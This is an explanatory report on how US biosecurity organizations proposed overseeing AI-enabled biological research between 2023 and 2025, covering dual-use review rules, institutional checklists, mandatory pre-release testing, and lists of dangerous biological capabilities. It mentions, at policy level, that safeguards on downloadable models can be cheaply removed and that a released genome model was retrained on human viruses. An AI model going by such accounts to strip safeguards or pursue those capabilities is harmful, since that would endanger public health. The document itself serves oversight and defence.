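# Biosecurity organizations' proposals for overseeing AI-enabled biological research, 2023–2025

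## Research oversight before AI and the organizations that proposed changes

Biosecurity policy is meant to keep dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the knowledge of how to make them, away from people who would use them to do harm. Most U.S. biosecurity policy regulates laboratories by setting who may hold a virus, how they must contain it, and which experiments need review before they start. Artificial intelligence has moved some of the work out of the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who used a model trained on biological data to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, the first case of generative AI design at the scale of a whole genome. The virus infects bacteria, not people, but it was designed on a computer, and most of the older rules do not cover that step.

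A model that designs a virus on a computer falls outside rules written for laboratory work. Between 2023 and 2025, several US organizations considered who should check this work. The options were the university that employs the researcher, the model's developer, whoever controls access to the model, and the company that makes DNA from the finished design. Most of the organizations wanted more than one of these to be involved. Their proposals are easier to understand alongside the review system the government already had.

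### How dual-use review worked

A study of how a virus spreads can help vaccine developers or someone who wants to make it spread further. Much of biology is "dual use" in this loose sense. The government used a narrower term, dual use research of concern (DURC), for life-sciences research whose results someone could directly misuse to seriously threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

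Federal review of such research began with the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), under which agencies reviewed the work they funded or carried out. Two years later, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy gave the institutions that do the research a role in oversight. *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) explains the office's rules, which took effect in September 2015 and were still in force when the first AI proposals appeared in 2023.

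Under those rules, the process started with the principal investigator, the scientist who runs a project. For example, a virologist working with highly pathogenic avian influenza, one of 15 agents and toxins on the government's list, had to report the project to the university because of the virus alone. The virologist also had to say whether the work might produce any of seven listed effects. According to a National Institutes of Health presentation on the policy, these include changing the range of hosts an agent can infect and re-creating an extinct agent.

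The first draft of the rules required scientists only to report the agent. Nine of the 14 public comments on this point favored having them judge the likely effects too. Four opposed this on the grounds that the judgment is subjective and that scientists lack the expertise to make it about their own work. The Office of Science and Technology Policy sided with the majority.

The project then went to an institutional review entity (IRE), a committee of at least five people that had to include members who understood biosafety and biosecurity. A university could set up a new committee or use its existing biosafety committee, and most institutions that commented preferred the latter. The committee checked the virologist's assessment and decided whether the project met the definition of DURC. Either way, the university had 30 days to report the result to the government.

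If the answer was yes, the committee and the virologist weighed the risks against the benefits, and the university worked with the funding agency on a risk mitigation plan, which set out how to do the work safely and communicate the results. The university had 90 days from the committee's decision to submit a draft, and the agency had 60 days from receiving it to approve a final version. The research could not go ahead until the agency approved the plan, so a project might wait five months. After that, the committee reviewed the plan at least once a year.

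The National Institutes of Health's official question-and-answer guide, *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014), stresses that research labeled DURC can still be conducted and published.

For anyone thinking about AI, the system had two limits.

This oversight depended on federal money. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) points out that such policies do not have the force of law. Agencies write them into the terms of grants, and the penalty for ignoring them is the loss of funding. A university that took any federal money for life sciences had to review all its work with the 15 agents, including projects that a private foundation paid for. A company that took no such money did not have to review anything, though the government encouraged it to. The Federal Select Agent Program,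 which registers the people and laboratories that handle certain pathogens and toxins, does carry legal penalties. But according to the National Institutes of Health guide, its regulations do not apply to research information, and a computer model produces only information.

Review was also limited to research that "directly involves" one of the listed agents in a form that scientists have not weakened. In February 2013, officials had asked the public whether the rules should also cover *in silico* experiments, which are done entirely by computer. Among the few responses, two supported the idea and two asked for guidance on how a committee would review such studies. The Office of Science and Technology Policy kept the scope narrow because this kind of review was new to many institutions, but it committed to reconsidering the scope later.

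The government's definition of the life sciences already included bioinformatics and modeling, yet a computer study of a listed virus escaped review because nobody handled the virus. Later policies changed this only slightly. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) encouraged institutions to review some computational work voluntarily. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the policy that replaced it in July 2026 does not prohibit purely computational research unless an "entity of concern" is involved.

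### General-purpose models and biological AI tools

In this debate, "AI" refers to two kinds of system. General-purpose models are the large language models behind chatbots. They learn mostly from text and can answer questions on many subjects, including biology. Biological AI tools learn from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and produce predictions or designs. Carter and Butchello (2026) define them this way in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* and add that many pose no significant security risk. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Many of the documents call these tools "biological design tools", or BDTs.

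*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguished language models from biological design tools because they pose different risks. A language model might help someone without training overcome obstacles that defeated earlier weapons programs. Sandbrink worried more about the combination of the two, which could make biological agents more harmful and also accessible to many more people. The distinction has since become less clear, because developers now attach chat interfaces to biological design software so that people with little expertise can run it.

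A handful of well-funded companies build the leading language models. Most publicly documented biological models instead come from universities, followed by research institutes and corporations, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. Epoch AI acknowledges that its count is limited because little is known about what drug and biotechnology companies build for their own use.

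Low cost is part of the explanation. Zakaria (2026) notes in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that many biological tools need only modest computing power and open data, so a university group can afford them.

Researchers habitually release these tools openly because other scientists need them to check, repeat and build on results. Carter and Butchello found that most scientific journals and many funders require open release, so a researcher who withholds a model may have trouble publishing the paper about it. *AI and biosecurity* (*Science*, 2024) notes that academics are also under pressure to publish quickly and that model developers often know little about biosecurity. It concludes that voluntary risk assessment by developers will not be enough. The four commenters raised much the same doubt about laboratory scientists a decade earlier.

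Companies have more reason to restrict access to their tools. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra of the research organization RAND says that access to many of the industry's tools and data is already restricted because they are proprietary, and that the open-source ones are more concerning. Some companies offer partial access. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 online, but it gives the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it independently) only to people who can show an academic or other noncommercial affiliation. Even then, an open alternative may follow quickly. Boltz-1, an open-source competitor, came out six months after AlphaFold 3, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan*.

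The old review system fits both kinds of model badly. A university group that builds a protein model probably has a review committee on campus but no obligation to consult it, while a company that builds a chatbot may have no committee at all. This is partly why the proposals differ. An organization that worries mostly about academic tools will tend to look to universities, funders and journals for oversight, while one that worries mostly about chatbots will tend to look to the companies that train them.

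### Who made the proposals

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology is the only one of the five main bodies with any official standing. Congress created it as an independent commission within the legislative branch through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022. Its 12 members include two senators and two members of the House of Representatives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). It advises Congress but cannot impose rules. Its subject is much wider than misuse, since Congress asked it how the United States should develop and secure biotechnology as a whole, and it gave considerable attention to competition with China.

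The other four are outside advocates and researchers, with no power beyond persuasion.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is a university research center founded in 1998 by D. A. Henderson, the epidemiologist who led the global campaign against smallpox. It writes mainly for policymakers. Its *AIxBio* page lists mostly replies to federal agencies' requests for comment on draft rules and guidance, along with journal articles and testimony. One of the replies, from April 2024, is to the Commission.

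The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a nonprofit founded in 2001 by former senator Sam Nunn and media owner Ted Turner to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. Its biology program develops technical safeguards and policy, and it addresses the people who build, fund and host biological tools more than the other organizations do. NTI produced the framework by Carter and Butchello with funding from Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity grantmaker. The framework came out in January 2026 but grew out of interviews and a workshop held in 2025.

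Helena is an organization that picks global problems and runs a separate project on each, this one through nonprofits including the Helena Group Foundation. According to Helena's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI*, the organization's staff began consulting nearly 100 experts in January 2023, then convened senior people from government, industry and academia for two and a half days at the Rockefeller Foundation's center in Bellagio, Italy. Mark Dybul, a physician and Helena member, wrote up the outcome as a chairperson's statement, addressed chiefly to governments. Many participants held government posts and contributed on condition that nobody attribute their remarks to them, so the public endorsements come from a separate list of experts. Helena itself says the statement influenced US executive orders on AI.

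Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the Federation of American Scientists in 1945 to bring technical advice into public policy. It mostly addresses the federal government. In June 2025 it held a roundtable on AI and biology with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and published the results as *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026).

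The main documents from 2023 to 2025 are these:

- 2023: Helena, *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (chairperson's statement)
- 2023: Federation of American Scientists, *Bio x AI: Policy Recommendations for a New Frontier*
- October 2023: NTI, *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*
- December 2023: Center for Health Security, takeaways from its meeting on AI and biotechnology
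- January 2024: National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, white paper on AI and biology
- June 2024: Center for Health Security, *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (preprint)
- August 2024: Center for Health Security researchers and others, *AI and biosecurity*
- November 2024: NTI, *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*
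- December 2024: Center for Health Security, response to the US AI Safety Institute on chemical and biological AI models
- April 2025: National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, final report
- May 2025: Center for Health Security, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*
- August 2025: Center for Health Security, *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*

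## Extending institutional review to computational biology

The least disruptive way to oversee biological AI tools would be to extend the existing dual-use review system to them. A university committee that already reviews work with dangerous viruses would also review models trained on data about such viruses.

In September 2023, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public how to revise its dual-use rules, including whether some in silico research should need review. One group that argued strongly for relying on universities nevertheless thought it was too early for them to review models.

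### Why use the committees that exist

Inglesby, Cicero and colleagues (2023), in *Response to OSTP RFI on Policies for Oversight of DURC and P3CO*, argued that researchers and their institutions have the earliest and clearest view of whether a project is dangerous and are best placed to find a safer way to do the same work. They added that a federal funder may not know enough about the details to notice a problem. Inglesby and Cicero run the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, but all 27 signatories wrote in their individual capacities.

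Scientists change their plans during a project, usually for good reasons, so a check at the time of funding will miss some concerns. Inglesby and colleagues wanted researchers to flag concerns at least in their annual progress reports, and ideally at any point in the grant. A committee on the same campus can handle these concerns more easily than an agency in Washington. Inglesby and colleagues also hoped that responsibility for review would change researchers' habits, as it had in animal research, where scientists now take for granted that they should use fewer animals and cause them less discomfort.

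Local review may also be faster. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a nonprofit partnership of researchers and companies, listed speed as a benefit in its *Potential Changes to the Policies for Oversight of Dual Use Research* (2023), though it had many doubts about the rest of the idea.

These arguments concerned laboratory work, but the one about timing applies even more strongly to models, because a laboratory can destroy a sample but nobody can recall a model that strangers have downloaded. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) reports that many participants at an April 2025 workshop made this point and wanted risk assessment as early as possible and at several stages. A university can review a model at the planning stage, whereas a DNA company sees only an order for something a customer has already designed.

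Some universities already review more than the rules require. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of biosafety and biosecurity staff conducted in March and April 2024. Of the 180 academic respondents who answered the question, 93 said their workplace reviewed experiments that the DURC policy did not cover. Those extra reviews may only involve pathogens outside the policy's list of 15, so the figure is evidence that committees will go beyond the list, but only weak evidence that they could assess an AI protein model.

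### From "premature" to a request to Congress

The White House had suggested a definition of the computational work that might need review. It covered models that directly enable someone to design an enhanced pandemic pathogen, or another pathogen or toxin within the policy's scope. It also covered datasets that link genetic or protein sequences to harmful functions well enough for someone to build such a model.

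Inglesby and colleagues called it "premature" to include either. Nobody had had time to work out which kinds of information were most dangerous or how review would affect research already under way, and biosafety committees had never overseen computational work. It might also be hard to know in advance whether someone would misuse a model built for a benign purpose. Inglesby and colleagues worried that clumsy rules could backfire, since a computer study is sometimes safer than enhancing a real virus.

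This argument was about timing, since the same reply accepted that oversight should eventually cover some in silico work and urged the government to set a target for producing recommendations with its biosecurity advisory board.

In a later brief, *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asks Congress for narrow legislation that could extend federal dual-use research oversight to in silico research and to the private sector. It also proposes standards for evaluating models and a process for deciding whether to restrict access to sensitive datasets. The Center describes present risks as low but argues for acting because both fields are moving fast and the government has given no guidance about which risks matter most.

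The brief does not explain what had changed since 2023, or say which computational projects a committee would have to review. The second omission matters because the scientists' main objection in 2023 was that nobody could yet say which projects should need review. "In silico research" includes much ordinary biology, such as comparing gene sequences or modeling how an outbreak spreads. The brief's stated aim, to prevent pathogens that could cause a global mass-casualty event, suggests that few projects would need review, but a university would need a definition it could apply to a particular project.

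Universities had already objected to the White House's version. COGR, an association of more than 200 research universities and related institutions, argued in its *Response to Request for Information on Potential Changes to the Policies* (2023) that its members would have a new duty to monitor bioinformatics research. It also argued that in silico results are only predictions, and that the existing rules apply once someone tests them in a laboratory. Restrictions on publishing data could also do harm, as vaccine work would have suffered if officials had limited access to the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19. The University of California warned in *UC Comments on OSTP's RFI on Proposed Changes to DURC and P3CO* that a broad approach could slow in silico work and draw attention away from the riskiest research.

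COGR is right that a design on a computer cannot infect anyone, but its argument is weaker for a model that other people can use. A university group can publish a model without testing any designs, and someone at an institution with no review committee can then do the laboratory work. Even at a university that follows the rules, the 2014 policy would cover the laboratory work only if it involved one of the 15 listed agents.

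### Crook's checklists

The Johns Hopkins brief says who the rules should cover but says little about what a committee would do with a model. Oliver Crook, a machine learning expert and postdoctoral researcher at the University of Oxford, had proposed a procedure in the Federation of American Scientists' *Bio x AI* in December 2023. The procedure, which Crook calls self-governance, borrows from the biosafety committees that universities already run.

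Researchers would fill in a checklist and make an ethics declaration at each of three stages: research, development and deployment. The form would combine fixed questions with guided free text. Researchers would report the model's size, the computing power it uses and its training data, so that reviewers could compare it with existing models. They would also state the intended use, any dual-use behavior they had identified, and anything they had done to reduce harmful capabilities.

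Checklists for dual-use research already existed. Crook notes that some machine learning venues had introduced similar policies, and *Dual-Use Quickscan* describes a web tool for assessing the dual-use potential of life-science projects. Crook wanted to make the practice more formal and repeat it throughout a model's development.

The checklists would go to a small multidisciplinary committee that each institution would elect from its own ranks. To limit the workload, the committee would consider only models that met the specifications in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI or that counted as dual use research of concern (DURC). The DURC category would have added little at the time because it did not cover computer studies. Coverage therefore depended mostly on the executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

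The committee would weigh the value of the work and make recommendations. If it could not evaluate the benefit, or if the outcomes were largely unpredictable, it would work with the developer to adjust the plan. It would publish its meeting proceedings, leaving out sensitive intellectual property. The National Institutes of Health and other funders would receive each checklist, signed by the institution, and each would become public when the project ended, for example when the paper was published.

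Crook proposed that the National Institutes of Health lead the effort. Its Office of Science Policy would guide life-science funders as they wrote the checklist with model developers, private funders, publishers and nonprofits. Crook asked for $5 million: $1.5 million for a director of ethics and other staff, $1 million for outreach to institutions and updates to the checklist, $1.5 million for outside researchers to audit the checklists and committees, and $1 million for evaluation, since the checklists would need revising every year.

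### A protein model at each stage

Suppose a university group wants to train a model on viral protein sequences to help vaccine designers predict how a virus might change. The model meets the executive order's specifications, so the committee has to review it. Crook leaves the contents of the three checklists to whoever writes them, so some of the details below are guesses.

At the research stage, the group has a plan and a dataset but no results. The committee sees which viruses the data cover, how big the model will be, how much computing the group expects to use and what the model is for. It can still change almost anything. It might suggest leaving out data on the most dangerous viruses, or ask the group to set aside time for safety tests. These changes are easy to make because the group has not started training.

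By the development stage, the group has a working model and can report what it does. The model might be good at predicting which mutations help a virus escape the immune system, which both vaccine designers and attackers would want to know. In a separate proposal in the same collection, Richard Moulange and Sophie Rose use a nearly identical example to argue that such capabilities are entirely dual-use. The committee can recommend more testing or added safeguards, or ask the group to retrain the model on less data.

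Retraining a model without the withheld data would be expensive and might not achieve much. Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology told the National Academies workshop that withholding data makes a model less useful for developing countermeasures, and that a determined attacker could retrain the model on data from other sources.

At the deployment stage, the committee sees how the group plans to release the model. It can suggest offering the model through a website while keeping the weights private, or releasing it only to certain researchers. This is the last point at which its advice can make a difference, because once the group posts the weights online, the committee cannot get them back if someone later discovers a dangerous use.

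The committee can only recommend, so the group in this example could ignore its advice at all three stages and release the model anyway. Crook's proposal has no equivalent of the funding agency's power to hold up a DURC project. Refusing to provide the institution's signature would probably worry a funder, but Crook does not say whether a committee could refuse or what would happen if it did.

Crook expects outsiders to read the published checklists and raise concerns. But attackers could also use a public checklist of a model's dual-use behavior to decide which model to download. The only exception to publication that Crook names is for intellectual property, and a workable version would also need one for security.

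### What the form would miss

A checklist works well for facts that a researcher knows and has no reason to hide. It would reliably show that a group had trained a model on viral data. It would also make a scientist who had never thought about misuse spend an afternoon considering it, which could help. Sean Ekins, who runs a drug discovery company, told the National Academies workshop that his team had used its AI model to design molecules resembling known toxins, including a chemical weapon, for a conference presentation. Ekins had no training in dual-use issues and had not done a risk assessment, so almost any checklist would have included a question useful to him.

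A committee learns less from intended use, since the group in the example could truthfully write "vaccine design" on all three forms. Workshop participants compared general biological models to a 3D printer, which can make a gun regardless of what its designer intended.

Researchers also have reasons to give reassuring answers. EBRC pointed out that scientists' desire to avoid delay may affect, even unconsciously, how they judge whether their own work could have a worrying result. Crook proposes having several parties check the form, paying outside researchers to audit it and letting the public read it. These checks should catch careless or dishonest entries about data or computing power, because an auditor can compare them with the model, but an auditor would find it much harder to show that a scientist should have foreseen a particular misuse.

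The most serious difficulty is that a model's abilities may be unknown until someone tests it. Crook partly addresses this by repeating the review after the research stage and having the committee adjust the plan when outcomes are largely unpredictable. But outcomes are largely unpredictable for a great many new models, so committees would either intervene constantly or learn to ignore the rule.

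The later checklists also have a loophole, because they require researchers to report only dual-use behavior they have "already" identified. A group that runs no tests can truthfully report nothing, and will look safer than a group that searched carefully and found a problem. The yearly revision could fix this by requiring tests, but few were available in 2023. Moulange and Rose reported no public evidence that anyone had evaluated biological tools for dangerous capabilities, and no standards for doing so.

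Pannu (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* that developers often release more capable biological models without basic safety assessments. Pannu, a Johns Hopkins scholar who had signed the 2023 reply and was again speaking personally, wanted the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop ways to assess these models before development and again before release. A university committee could then ask for the result of a specific test, which is much easier than judging a model from a description.

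Pannu also identified a problem that reviewing the model would not solve. The National Institutes of Health's biosafety guidelines assume that a researcher deliberately chooses which genetic changes to make, and reviewers use that choice to decide how much protection the work needs. With a generative model, the model proposes the changes. Pannu asked Congress to make the agency specify when a human biosafety expert should review those designs. The last of Crook's three reviews takes place at deployment, but users might keep producing designs with the tool for years afterward.

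### Whether committees could cope

Universities have review committees, but many have few staff to support them. In the survey by Gillum and colleagues, about 70 percent of those who described how they divided their time said they spent at least three-quarters of it on biosafety, which is mostly about preventing accidents. Academic respondents rated funding for DURC oversight at 2.13 out of 5. Twenty percent of respondents from one-person teams reported reviews beyond what the policy required, compared with 56 percent from teams of five or more. Larger teams also tend to work at institutions that do more high-risk research, so hiring staff would not necessarily produce the same result elsewhere.

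EBRC expected that if the scope of review widened, some overloaded institutions would shut down research they could not review, while others would set the threshold for review so high that risky projects went unreviewed. It was also almost certain that institutions would reach different conclusions about similar work. One university could recommend keeping a model's weights private, for example, while another let a group release a very similar model.

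Crook's limits on coverage would keep the number of reviews down, and a committee drawn from several disciplines could include someone who understands machine learning. But none of the $5 million is set aside to pay the committees. Large research universities could probably manage, while a small college might struggle to find even one suitable member.

Sharing expertise would be cheaper than hiring it at every institution. Inglesby and colleagues suggested a central committee that institutions could use remotely or under contract. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends a national panel to advise local committees on difficult cases. Either would lose some of the local knowledge that made universities attractive reviewers, but biosafety officers who are unfamiliar with protein models need an expert to consult.

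### Companies without federal grants

Crook says that "each institute" using AI-enabled biology should elect a committee, but the proposal has no way to make companies do so. It relies on pressure from funders and publishers, which have little influence over a company that pays for its own research and keeps the results private. Crook presents the checklists as one measure among several and expects DNA screening to catch some misuse later. That is reasonable for a voluntary scheme, but it leaves companies out of the review.

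At the National Academies workshop, Ekins described the position of a small firm: "I own my own company, so I am the oversight." Companies also seem less inclined than universities to conduct voluntary reviews. In the survey by Gillum and colleagues, 12 of 44 respondents at for-profit institutions (27 percent) reported reviews beyond the DURC policy, about half the academic rate. The comparison is only a rough guide because so few respondents worked at for-profit institutions.

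Inglesby and colleagues pointed to federal rules on human subjects research as one legal model for going further. Those rules can reach private organizations when an agency takes the necessary administrative steps. The group preferred that approach to the National Institutes of Health's guidelines on recombinant DNA, which cover privately funded projects at any organization that receives the agency's support for such research but are voluntary for everyone else. The source of funding mattered little to the group, since an experiment would pose the same danger to the public whoever paid for it.

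The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security took up this argument in its briefs to Congress. *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* (2025) asks lawmakers to apply the government's 2024 dual-use policy to privately funded research, and the Center's brief on AI asks them to extend it to both the private sector and in silico work. A statute could reach companies that Crook's checklists could not, but it would still need to specify which agency enforces the rule and what happens to a firm that ignores it.

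Extending review to universities alone could make matters worse. EBRC warned that researchers who found new rules too restrictive might leave for institutions the rules didn't cover. Moving a virology laboratory is slow and expensive, but a computational biologist may need little more than a new employer and a cloud computing account. If Congress wants committees to review models, it has good reason to include companies from the start.

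## Testing AI models for dangerous biological capabilities

A university committee reviewing a protein model has to rely mostly on the developers' written description of it. Testing the model instead can reveal abilities that the developers never looked for, and it works the same way whether they belong to a university or to a company with no federal grants. But someone has to decide what to test for and which results are bad enough to act on. The organizations that favored testing mostly wanted the government to make those decisions, so that developers would not each set their own standard.

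The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security worked out this idea in the most detail, in papers and replies to federal agencies starting in February 2024.

### Two risks to test for first

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to produce guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do, including in biosecurity. NIST asked the public for advice. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments*, replied for the Center that NIST should start with two risks:

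- An AI system could speed up or simplify the return of a virus that could cause a pandemic and that is now extinct or exists only in laboratories and virus repositories.
- An AI system could help someone create a new or enhanced biological agent that could start a pandemic.

In both cases the danger comes from a lack of immunity. People have some immunity to the virus strains that circulate today, so those strains are unlikely to start a pandemic, but they have no such protection against a virus that died out long ago or one that has never existed. Anthrax ranked lower because, although it can be deadly, it does not spread efficiently from person to person.

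The list was short because NIST had little time, and the Center expected the government to cover other harms later. Until then, a model that helped someone design a toxin could pass every priority test.

The advice covered both large language models and biological design tools. At a minimum, tests would measure whether a system gave users better access than public sources did to genetic information about new pandemic pathogens, or to methods that make such pathogens quicker, cheaper or easier to produce. Pannu and colleagues wanted developers to hold back any system whose release would reveal new information of this kind until they had changed the system or added safeguards that users could not remove. Researchers had already shown that anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards at low cost.

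Vaccine developers might need a model with a dangerous ability, so such a model would not always have to be kept from everyone. The Center asked NIST to explain when AI developers should modify a model and when they should limit who can use it.

### Who could make a developer run a test

NIST could publish guidance, but developers could ignore it. In April 2024 the Center wrote to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress. It wrote jointly with the Federation of American Scientists, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biology program and the Scowcroft Institute of International Affairs at Texas A&M University.

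Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues (2024), in *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options*, asked the Commission to recommend mandatory testing. Anyone developing a model with significant dual-use risks would have to evaluate it and "red team" it (deliberately try to make it do something dangerous). Highly capable models would need a check for pandemic-level risks before deployment, and developers would have to reduce any they found, for example by limiting the training data or making the model "unlearn" some of it.

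A federal agency would then audit the models by checking the developers' work and running its own tests. The four organizations pointed out that it was unclear whether any agency had the legal authority to do this, or what authority the government could use to act if a test found a model dangerous. If a company discovered that its model could help start a pandemic and decided to release it anyway, officials might have no legal way to stop it.

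In their response, the organizations proposed that the auditing agency report to Congress on the new powers it would need, rather than specifying those powers themselves. Under this proposal, audits could begin before anyone was able to act on a bad result. The organizations also supported the Commission's idea of an independent group to assess risks, provided that the Commission first defined the group's duties.

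### A federal agency with power over release

In August 2024, Doni Bloomfield of Fordham University's law school, Pannu and colleagues called for a law to fill this gap. The law proposed in *AI and biosecurity* would let a federal agency require an independent evaluation of certain biological models before release and impose safety measures if necessary. The agency would develop the tests with the new US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. The rules would apply to private companies as well as scientists with federal grants.

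By then, more than 100 people, many of them academic developers of biological models, had signed a voluntary pledge to evaluate their systems before release. Bloomfield and colleagues welcomed the pledge but noted that society does not rely on scientists' promises alone to contain live Ebola virus.

Most biological models would be exempt. The agency would cover models trained with a very large amount of computing power on very large quantities of biological data. It would also cover models trained with less computing power on especially sensitive data that few people could obtain, such as new data linking viruses' genes to their capacity for pandemic spread.

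#### Why computing power matters

Rules of this kind measure computing power by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Bloomfield and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and models trained with more computing power are generally more capable. A threshold therefore gives officials an easy way to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

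The 10²⁶ threshold came from the executive order, which applied it to AI models in general but set a lower one, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues offered the higher figure only as an example, but it was a poor fit for specialized biological models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations*, sent to the AI Safety Institute in December 2024, treats 10²³ as the frontier for biological models at the time, so a threshold a thousand times higher would probably have covered none of them.

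Any threshold set at a fixed number of operations will become outdated, because better algorithms and chips let developers achieve the same result with fewer. It will also miss small models trained on dangerous data, so both proposals included a separate test for sensitive data.

#### What the plan took from dual-use review

Experts had spent years deciding which experiments on pathogens deserved review, and Bloomfield and colleagues proposed using the same concerns to guide tests of AI models. A dual-use committee asks whether an experiment might make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease, or evade the immune system or medical treatments, so an evaluator would ask whether a model could plausibly help do any of those things.

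The main advantage of testing over Crook's checklists is that the evaluator can measure what a finished model does, while the committee has to predict the results of work not yet done.

Rules for human trials also offered a precedent for applying oversight to companies. The Food and Drug Administration requires trials that support drug approvals to meet ethical standards, whoever pays for them.

#### What would happen after a bad result

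Officials would set the thresholds for action in advance. For a test of whether AI can run the laboratory work of building a virus, the threshold might be the percentage of steps that AI had fully automated. If a model crossed a threshold, officials could limit access to it or require the developer to offer it only through an online interface, though they would favor openness by default. Bloomfield and colleagues expected the tests to show no substantial risks from models available in 2024. They wanted the system in place early because scientists could already produce high-quality data on what makes pathogens dangerous, and would probably soon produce much more of it at lower cost.

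Testing a model before release does not measure what it can do after others modify it, a weakness the paper illustrates with Evo, a model trained on genomes. Evo's developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data, then published the model's weights. Within weeks, other scientists had trained it further on a harmless family of viruses that infect humans. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledged that oversight would have to account for such changes but did not explain how a test could do so.

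A US law would at least have covered many of the relevant developers. Of 59 publications describing biological models, 58 percent had an American author. So did the publications describing 18 of the 20 models trained with the most computing power.

Some researchers thought that regulation was premature. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) quotes Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who wrote *Barriers to Bioweapons* and argued that scientists first need to understand what the models can do. This is a weak objection to compulsory testing, since testing is one of the best ways to find out. The objection is stronger against giving an agency power over release, because officials would be relying on tests that nobody had yet built for most biological models.

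### From lists of germs to capabilities of concern

The developers had voluntarily pledged to look for dangerous capabilities, but their pledge did not define them. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, June 2024) proposed a way to choose which capabilities to test for.

They recommended testing what a model can do or help someone do, rather than its knowledge of particular pathogens. Lists of agents, like the one in the older dual-use rules, are clear and easy to follow, and remain useful for controlling who can obtain physical samples. But a model might help create something on no list, and officials who rely on lists may stop watching for new dangers.

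The older rules also listed seven worrying effects an experiment might have, and Pannu and colleagues matched each to things AI might help someone do. They thought "bioweapons planning", a common subject of early chatbot tests, was too vague and left too much out. It also depends on what a user intends, but an accidental pandemic could be just as bad as a deliberate one.

Companies had no common approach. The paper surveys what 12 AI developers had published about biological testing by mid-March 2024. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had described their methods in detail, and six had published nothing. None of the academic groups that built biological models had shared an evaluation method.

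That summer, the Center brought together experts in biology, AI and national security to decide which abilities mattered most. They identified seven "capabilities of concern", which *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer et al., 2024) presented in *Nature*. These include designing viruses that evade immunity, helping a pathogen spread within or between species, and adapting an animal pathogen to humans. Another is using a pathogen's genetic data to predict how a disease will spread. Public health agencies would welcome a model that could do this, so finding a capability of concern is not enough to decide whether a developer should withhold a model.

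*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) updated the earlier scheme to match the government's 2024 dual-use policy, which divides research into two categories. The first covers nine worrying effects across a range of pathogens and toxins. The second covers four kinds of work with pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Pannu and colleagues wanted testing to start with the second category.

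Most of the capabilities Pannu and colleagues listed were still emerging. Scientists had fully achieved and validated only one of the examples, the design of virus variants that escape immunity. Pannu and colleagues argued that it would be very informative to learn that the vast majority of biological models lacked these abilities. This is a good answer to the worry that testing assumes the models are dangerous, if evaluators publish reassuring results as readily as alarming ones.

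The list does not include the level of performance at which a model becomes a concern. Pannu and colleagues wanted every test to have such a threshold, set in advance and linked to a specific response, but they left the numbers to governments and scientists.

### Testing a model without creating the danger

The obvious way to test whether a model can make a virus spread more easily is to ask it to redesign a dangerous virus. If the model succeeds, the evaluators have a harmful design that may never have existed before, and they would have to build the virus to be sure the design works.

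In its December 2024 reply, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security generally advised against this kind of red teaming for biological models. A language model can spread existing dangerous information, but a biological model might produce something new. Other countries might also mistake a government's experiments for a weapons program.

The Center preferred proxy tests, which use a safer task that depends on a similar ability. For example, evaluators might ask a model to make a harmless microbe spread more easily. Bloomfield and colleagues had suggested testing whether AI-controlled robots could build a benign pathogen without human help, to indicate whether they could build a dangerous one.

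Another kind of proxy takes less work because it uses tests that developers already run to show their models' performance. The developers of ESM3, a large protein model, did this with ProteinGym, a collection of laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. The model predicts the effect of each mutation, and evaluators compare the predictions with the measurements. A model that does well on viral proteins has learned something about how viruses can change.

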